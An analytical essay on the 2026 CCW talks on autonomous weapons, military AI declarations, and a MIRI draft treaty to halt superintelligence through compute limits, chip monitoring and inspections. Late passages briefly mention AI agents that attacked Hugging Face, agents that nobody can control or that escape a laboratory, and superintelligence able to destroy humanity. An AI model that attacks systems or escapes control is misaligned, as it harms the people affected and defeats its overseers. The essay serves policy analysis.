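The conference opened on 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Campaigners wanted the negotiations to last one year. The conference instead gave the experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, along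 with other possible measures. In 2028 the experts are to recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol.

Much of the argument was over the word "negotiate". The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations refused to accept it, so the parties settled on "develop", according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the task was to "elaborate" an instrument and that the path to a binding one was "still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

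The mandate is better than another round of discussion, because the experts have a deadline and must address the question of legal form. But they will probably have to decide it by consensus, and any state that opposed binding rules in 2026 can oppose them again in 2028. Disputes about procedure also prevented the conference from conducting its usual review of how states apply the existing protocols.

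### Who opposed a stronger mandate

News reports mostly name the United States and Russia as opponents of binding rules. The Swiss broadcaster RTS, as cited by Yeni Şafak, reported that both opposed them, while AP, as relayed by NetNewsLedger, attributed the accusation to campaigners. Observers were shut out of many of the discussions, so outsiders cannot easily check who rejected which wording.

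The governments' statements in September give a more complicated picture:

- Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions, and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control.
- The United States did not reject a binding text in its statement. It asked for a mandate of several years with more meetings, and spoke of the work needed "to develop an instrument".
- India wanted deliberations to continue with enough time, and warned against stigmatising new technology.
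- Türkiye had told the experts that their work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.
- China and Britain called for a mandate that could win agreement, without asking for binding rules.

Russia's opposition is therefore clear from its own statements. The American position is less clear, although the outcome was close to what the United States had requested. Other governments share the blame, since Türkiye had publicly gone further than the United States.

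### Whether existing law is enough

Russia and the United States both start from the fact that the law of war already applies to autonomous weapons. A commander who sends a drone into a crowded market breaks the law whether or not a person chose the target. Russia adds that these weapons could reduce harm to civilians. A drone does not panic or seek revenge, and a broad ban might rule out a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than a frightened gunner. The United States prefers to work out how existing rules apply and have states voluntarily compare how they follow them.

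The ICRC replies that some rules are very hard for a machine to follow. Attacking a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight is unlawful, and software would have to recognise these conditions in smoke and confusion. The ICRC therefore proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus carrying troops can be a lawful target, but it becomes civilian again once they get off, and a drone launched an hour earlier may not detect the change.

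Austria is concerned that without common rules each country will interpret the law differently. Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, argued that governments must act before autonomous weapons become entrenched in military practice.

The claim that existing law is enough would be more convincing if more states reviewed their weapons. General rules also leave room for judgement, which a government under pressure will use in its own favour. But making the September elements binding would alone change little, because most of them restate existing law. The ICRC's two additions would do more to protect people, since a reviewer could check fairly easily whether a weapon's software includes people among its targets.

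### Negotiating without the main military powers

States have negotiated weapons treaties outside the CCW before when consensus failed. In 1996 its members agreed only to tighten their rules on landmines. Canada then invited willing governments to write a full ban on anti-personnel mines, and 122 states signed it in December 1997. Norway led a similar process on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and negotiators completed that treaty in 2008. The United States, Russia, China and India joined neither treaty.

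The treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions affected some countries that didn't join them. The United States used almost no anti-personnel mines for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, and its last manufacturer of cluster munitions announced in 2016 that it would stop making them. But this restraint weakened after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Both countries have used cluster munitions in the war, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all fear a Russian attack, have since left the landmine treaty.

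States could also pursue a treaty through the General Assembly. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade, and the Assembly adopted it by vote a few days later. Anews reports that Stop Killer Robots had named the Assembly as a possible forum if states could not agree in the CCW.

Some supporters of a treaty want to keep the talks in their current forum. South Africa asked for a negotiating mandate in September but warned against moving the talks elsewhere, and South Korea said that fragmented efforts would be less effective. The main objection is that a state could keep its drones and later restore the forbidden software, whereas a mine ban removes an object that inspectors can count and engineers can destroy. If the leading developers stayed out, the treaty would mostly bind countries that buy autonomous weapons or make parts for them.

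That could still be useful, because suppliers and banks may avoid a weapon that a hundred governments have outlawed, and an army that fights alongside members of the treaty must take their rules into account. A narrow ban on autonomous weapons that target people would have the best chance because, like the laser protocol, it would prohibit one kind of harm and leave other uses alone. It would be harder to win than the laser ban, since armies find small drones far more useful against soldiers than they ever found blinding lasers. Supporters lose little by letting the experts try until 2028 if they prepare an alternative in the meantime.

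### Political declarations

Some governments have also made political declarations, which state shared commitments but have no legal force. The United States launched one on the military use of AI and autonomy in February 2023. States that endorse it promise legal reviews, senior oversight of the most consequential uses, testing throughout a system's life, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration covers all military AI, including planning software that the CCW's definition leaves out.

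The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), also in 2023.

| Statement | Joined | Did not join |
|---|---|---|
| US-led declaration, 2023 | More than 50 states, including Britain, France and Japan | China, Russia, India |
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Russia, which the hosts did not invite |
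| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States | China |
| REAIM commitments, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries attending, including Britain, France and Ukraine | The United States, China |

Support fell as the texts became more specific. Both the United States and China accepted the first REAIM document, which was modest, but neither accepted the 2026 version, which set out 20 principles. The change of government in Washington also contributed to the decline. The A Coruña summit took place a few weeks after Hegseth's strategy called for faster adoption of AI.

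Few governments, if any, appear to have cancelled or redesigned a weapon because of these statements. The American declaration largely repeated policies that the Pentagon had already adopted, so endorsing it required little change in American policy. British ministers had likewise adopted their AI principles in 2022, before either process began. The declarations may have helped smaller countries write their first policies, and officials from endorsing states met in 2024 to compare methods. But nobody checks whether a state keeps its promises, and a new government can drop them without giving notice.

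### Human control of nuclear weapons

The major powers' most widely shared commitment on military AI is to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France each made this commitment in 2022. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control such decisions. Russia has made no equivalent commitment. The first version of the American declaration also included a sentence on nuclear weapons, but the version that other states endorsed in November 2023 omitted it.

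These promises mainly confirmed existing practice, and they were easy to make because no leader wants to hand the decision to a machine. The closest thing to a change in national rules came in December 2024, when Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

Other governments could not easily verify such a promise, since they would need to inspect some of the world's most secret computer systems. The promises also focus on the final decision to launch, while the greater danger may come earlier. In 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm partly because a real attack would have involved many more. If an AI system combined data from many sensors into a single confident warning, an officer in his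 position would have less reason to doubt it. A human would still decide whether to launch, but would have only a few minutes to find the error.

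## A draft agreement to halt superintelligence, and military programmes

Keeping a human in charge of nuclear launches restricts only one use of AI. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, have drafted a treaty that would limit how capable AI can become, in armies as well as companies. They published it in November 2025 and have revised it since. The July 2026 version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026), acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. But its 15 articles are detailed enough to work out what a ban on AI development would require of a defence ministry.

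### The premise

The drafters believe that artificial superintelligence (ASI) could kill everyone. They define ASI as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. In their view, developers do not know how to make such a system pursue the goals people intend, and may need decades to learn. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so a company or army might create a dangerous model by accident.

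Many people dispute this, and the drafters acknowledge that experts disagree widely about how hard the problem is and how likely a catastrophe would be. They argue that governments should stop even if the chance of extinction is only 10%.

If the premise is right, a defence exemption would defeat the treaty's purpose, because an ASI built by an army would be as dangerous as one built by a company, including to the army's own country.

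### Limits on training, chips and research

To train a model, computers perform a vast number of arithmetic operations. The drafters would prefer to limit what models can do, but they use the number of operations as a proxy because engineers can estimate it beforehand. Their compute thresholds, which they call best guesses, are:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Allowed without oversight |
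| Above 10²², up to the bans below | Allowed only with approved methods and inspectors' consent |
| More than 10²³ to retrain an existing model | Banned |
| More than 10²⁴ to train a new model | Banned |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the draft agreement's limit for new models. The drafters counted between 50 and 100 models that had passed that limit by mid-2025. Under the agreement, people could keep using these models but could not retrain them extensively.

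The treaty would also require any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept at a declared site. Governments would have 120 days to find, register and consolidate these clusters, and would update the register every 90 days. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and members would normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the treaty. The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic, since the draft's own appendix allows about two years to find the smallest clusters.

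According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), limits on training would not be enough by themselves, because better algorithms and hardware make a dangerous model easier to train. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on faster AI chips and on spreading a training run across many small sites. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

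A Coalition Technical Body would run the system. Its head would answer to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The two countries would also pay for the inspectorate.

### What 16 chips could do

A cluster of exactly 16 H100s would narrowly avoid registration. If each chip performed 989 trillion operations a second, about half its theoretical speed in the low-precision arithmetic that some developers use for training, the cluster would perform 16 × 989 × 10¹², or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶, operations a second. The first column below shows each threshold divided by that speed, and the other two columns apply the same assumptions to larger clusters.

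| Operations | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 7.3 days | 2.8 hours | 1.7 minutes |
| 10²³ | 73 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | 2 years | 12 days | 2.8 hours |

If the engineers used more precise 16-bit arithmetic, these times would roughly double. Either way, the owner of an unregistered cluster could pass the first threshold within a couple of weeks but would need years to train a banned new model.

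A hundred of these clusters could cut the time needed to reach 10²⁴ operations to about a week if their owner managed to link them efficiently. The draft forbids this, but inspectors would not routinely visit any of the clusters.

Better algorithms would help too. The drafters cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years despite the research ban, 16 chips could take 81 days to train a model as capable as one that requires 10²⁴ operations today. A December 2025 analysis by the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests that developers may be catching up with earlier models much faster than many people had expected. The Technical Body could lower the thresholds in response, but it would eventually have to monitor consumer computers, which the drafters consider impractical and undesirable.

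### What the draft would mean for armed forces

The draft has no defence exemption, unlike the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention, which both exclude military work. Each state would promise to stay within the limits itself and to enforce them on everyone in its jurisdiction.

But the treaty would not regulate weapons, so an autonomous drone that bombed the wrong house would not breach it. An army could use any model it already had to plan operations or choose targets. It could also train a small target-recognition program below 10²² operations without telling anyone, and the research behind it would probably count as a specific application.

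The treaty would constrain an army mainly when it wanted to adapt a large model. If the US Army planned to retrain a commercial language model on classified intelligence reports, using 5 × 10²² operations, it would have to give the Technical Body's staff supervised access to all the training code and data. It would then need written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors at the site.

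The draft offers some protection for secrets. Inspectors could not take away data or storage devices, and the site would log what they looked at. But another article requires the Technical Body to pass everything it learns to both governments unfiltered. It is hard to imagine either the Pentagon or the Chinese army accepting those terms. Each would probably keep its training runs small or rely on written instructions to an existing model, which the draft does not count as training, and each might also be tempted to cheat.

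The Technical Body could authorise larger runs for activities it considered safe, such as developing self-driving vehicles or medical technology. Military uses are not on the list, but nothing explicitly excludes them. Either country could veto an authorisation.

At sites that matter to national security, the Technical Body could rely more on automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access. The drafters expect armies and intelligence agencies to resist monitoring, partly because many of their large computers do no AI work. This compromise is sensible, but a government that wanted to hide a forbidden project would have a strong reason to put it at a site that qualified for lighter inspection. The drafters also admit that unequal treatment could make the agreement look unfair.

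### Checking a military data centre

Suppose a defence ministry declares 20,000 H100s on an air base and says it uses them only to run existing models. The chips alone would draw about 14 megawatts, so the site would need heavy power equipment and give off a lot of heat. The drafters think intelligence services could probably find sites with about 10,000 chips or more. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

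Military bases may be harder to search than these figures suggest, because they already have guards, power lines and large closed buildings. Sales records could show how many chips a country bought, but the drafters think smugglers had probably already moved between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the proposed limit, in about four months.

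From outside, nobody could tell whether the declared chips were running an old model or training a new one. The methods that could help are at very different stages:

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and electricity data | That a large site exists | In use |
| Cameras, seals and resident inspectors | Whether anyone has moved the chips | Routine at nuclear sites |
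| Measuring power, heat and network traffic | Whether the work looks like training | The sensors exist, but the tests for telling training from other work need development |
| Running declared jobs again | Whether the operator described them honestly | Research |
| Tamper-resistant controls inside chips | What the chips are doing, checked remotely | Research |

The drafters rely on a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers that it would take two to five years to develop controls inside chips that could withstand attack by a capable state. In late 2025 the drafters knew of no significant progress since then. A software update could enable existing chips to report their location, but the owner could decline to install it.

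Requiring slow cables between groups of chips may be the simplest and best way to restrict training while protecting secrets. With the techniques of 2025, chips that train a model have to exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one. Inspectors could check that nobody had replaced the cables, and would not need to read anything the ministry asked the model. The ministry would lose some legitimate uses of the site, since large physics simulations also need fast connections.

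Rerunning declared jobs would give stronger evidence but reveal more. The inspectors would need the ministry's program and data, or a sealed machine that repeated the job and reported only whether the results matched. Both governments would have to trust that machine. Nuclear scientists have worked for decades on a similar device to confirm that a warhead is genuine without revealing its design, which suggests that a trusted machine may take a long time to develop.

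In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work and that some of the verification methods may not be feasible.

If the Technical Body could not verify what a site was doing, the owner would have to switch off the chips. This is the draft's strongest rule, and it resembles the hold points of Britain's defence nuclear regulator. The rule would give a ministry that wanted to use its chips a reason to cooperate with inspectors.

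### Two members with a veto

The United States and China could each veto the Technical Body's decisions, so the US government could block an order to switch off the Pentagon's chips. Both countries would also have to agree to a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it.

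Once the Council approved an inspection, the accused state would have 24 hours to let the team in, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. These searches might catch someone carrying chips out, but staff inside could still delete a model.

The vetoes are there because neither the United States nor China would sign a treaty that let its main rival enter its bases at will. But they give the inspectorate less power over the two countries most likely to build ASI than over smaller members. If American intelligence found signs of a secret Chinese project and China refused an inspection, the United States could impose sanctions, withdraw from the treaty or use force.

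### Enforcement by force

The draft would let a member take "Protective Actions" against any country, inside or outside the treaty, if credible evidence showed that country was trying to build ASI. These could include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in an emergency, the member would have to try measures such as sanctions first. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

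The member would not need the Council's approval before attacking. The Council would judge the attack afterwards, but it acts by consensus, so the United States could veto any finding against an American strike.

Intelligence reports can also be wrong. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that did not exist, and a secret AI project would be harder to identify than a chemical weapons plant. A strike on a computer centre at a Chinese or American military base could look like the start of a wider war, because the same computers might support air defences or communications. A country that had promised not to retaliate would be unlikely to keep that promise if it believed more missiles were coming.

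The drafters reply that states already use force to stop weapons programmes, as when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They think writing the rules down would deter violators and make abuse less likely. Written limits might well restrain a government looking for a pretext to attack, but they would do much less to prevent an honest mistake between two nuclear powers. The vetoes on inspection would make such a mistake more likely.

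A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to destroy its large AI clusters or hand them over. Other members could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence. The drafters know of no treaty with withdrawal terms this strict, but a powerful country that had decided to leave would probably ignore these terms.

### The incentive to cheat

The drafters believe a country would gain nothing by cheating, because if ASI would kill everyone, a country that secretly built it would be destroying itself. They also expect a hidden project to leak, because it would need many staff and the treaty would offer whistleblowers asylum.

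This answer works only for governments that accept that ASI cannot be controlled. A general who thinks it can be would see it as the most valuable weapon ever made, and would fear that a rival thought the same. An army could also break the treaty for a smaller advantage. A model trained with five times the permitted computation might be much better at finding weaknesses in enemy networks without coming anywhere near superintelligence, so an army could train one and sincerely believe that it was endangering nobody.

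Some critics accept the danger but doubt that the halt needs to last for decades. A short pause might be enough if AI systems could do much of the research needed to make ASI safe. The drafters think the early systems may be too weak or too untrustworthy for this. Others object to a treaty that would have governments track researchers and their jobs. The drafters answer that a handful of people controlling ASI would threaten freedom far more, but the force of this answer again depends on how likely one thinks ASI is.

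Scher and colleagues believe their plan would work technically if governments adopted it today, but they also warn that progress in AI could make it less effective. The draft concentrates on training because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building ASI. Armies would keep whatever models they had when the treaty began, and limits on training would not prevent harm from models that are already trained, such as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

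### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The draft agreement draws heavily on nuclear treaties, and the comparison works best for materials. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, which few countries can make, and advanced AI needs chips from a similarly narrow supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors used in AI chips, and a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. Inspectors at a few factories could account for most new chips.

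Chips are less comparable to plutonium once they leave the factory. They have many lawful uses and emit no radiation that a detector could find. New algorithms also keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given model, whereas physics sets a fixed minimum amount of plutonium for a given bomb design.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the UN system, is a good model for the monitoring equipment. It uses over 1,400 cameras and monitors more than 700 facilities. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers to open their weapons programmes to the agency. The treaty also allows other countries to withdraw nuclear material from normal inspection to fuel submarines. Under the AI draft, the two leading military powers would accept checks that the nuclear treaty does not require of them.

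The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer comparison. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each country stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories, where they could weigh large vehicles as they left and sometimes X-ray them. The two hostile armies accepted this for 13 years. The inspectors could focus on large vehicles because missiles are hard to hide in small ones, but a trained model can be carried out of a building on a pocket-sized drive.

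A numerical limit on training also has a precedent. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Each could estimate the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves, whereas a training run produces no comparable signal. Even so, the treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two countries had agreed on better measurements, including some at the test sites.

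Nuclear treaties can also survive a failure. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb, but the treaty still restrains most other countries. If the drafters are right that a single failure could be fatal, their agreement would have to work better than any of the treaties it copies.

### The US–China dialogue

The two governments have so far agreed to much less. After President Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a separate channel for reporting AI incidents. Their officials had already discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

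As of early October 2026, the United States and China had not yet held the dialogue under its new name. The White House said they would do so by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The announcement did not specify when the incident channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what each side would disclose (InfoCom, 2026, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*).

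Neither government has said that the talks will cover its military programmes. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who worked on the channel before the summit, said the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Both governments face those dangers, but limits on their own armed forces would be a much harder subject.

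Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to be modest. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to tell each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that relations currently allow.

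A communication channel could be useful even without a treaty. If a Chinese company's agent accidentally shut down an American power station, a quick and believable explanation might prevent retaliation. The government responsible would find it harder to explain an agent that had escaped from a military laboratory, because it would have to reveal a secret project to its main rival. The channel may fail in the incidents most likely to start a war unless the two sides agree in advance how much they must disclose about military systems.

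The MIRI drafters outline a possible six-stage path to their treaty. In the second stage, before any limits on training, the two governments would set up secure communication, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, and notify each other before large training runs. The notices would be a first test of whether the idea could work for armed forces, since each army would have to tell the other about a model before training it.
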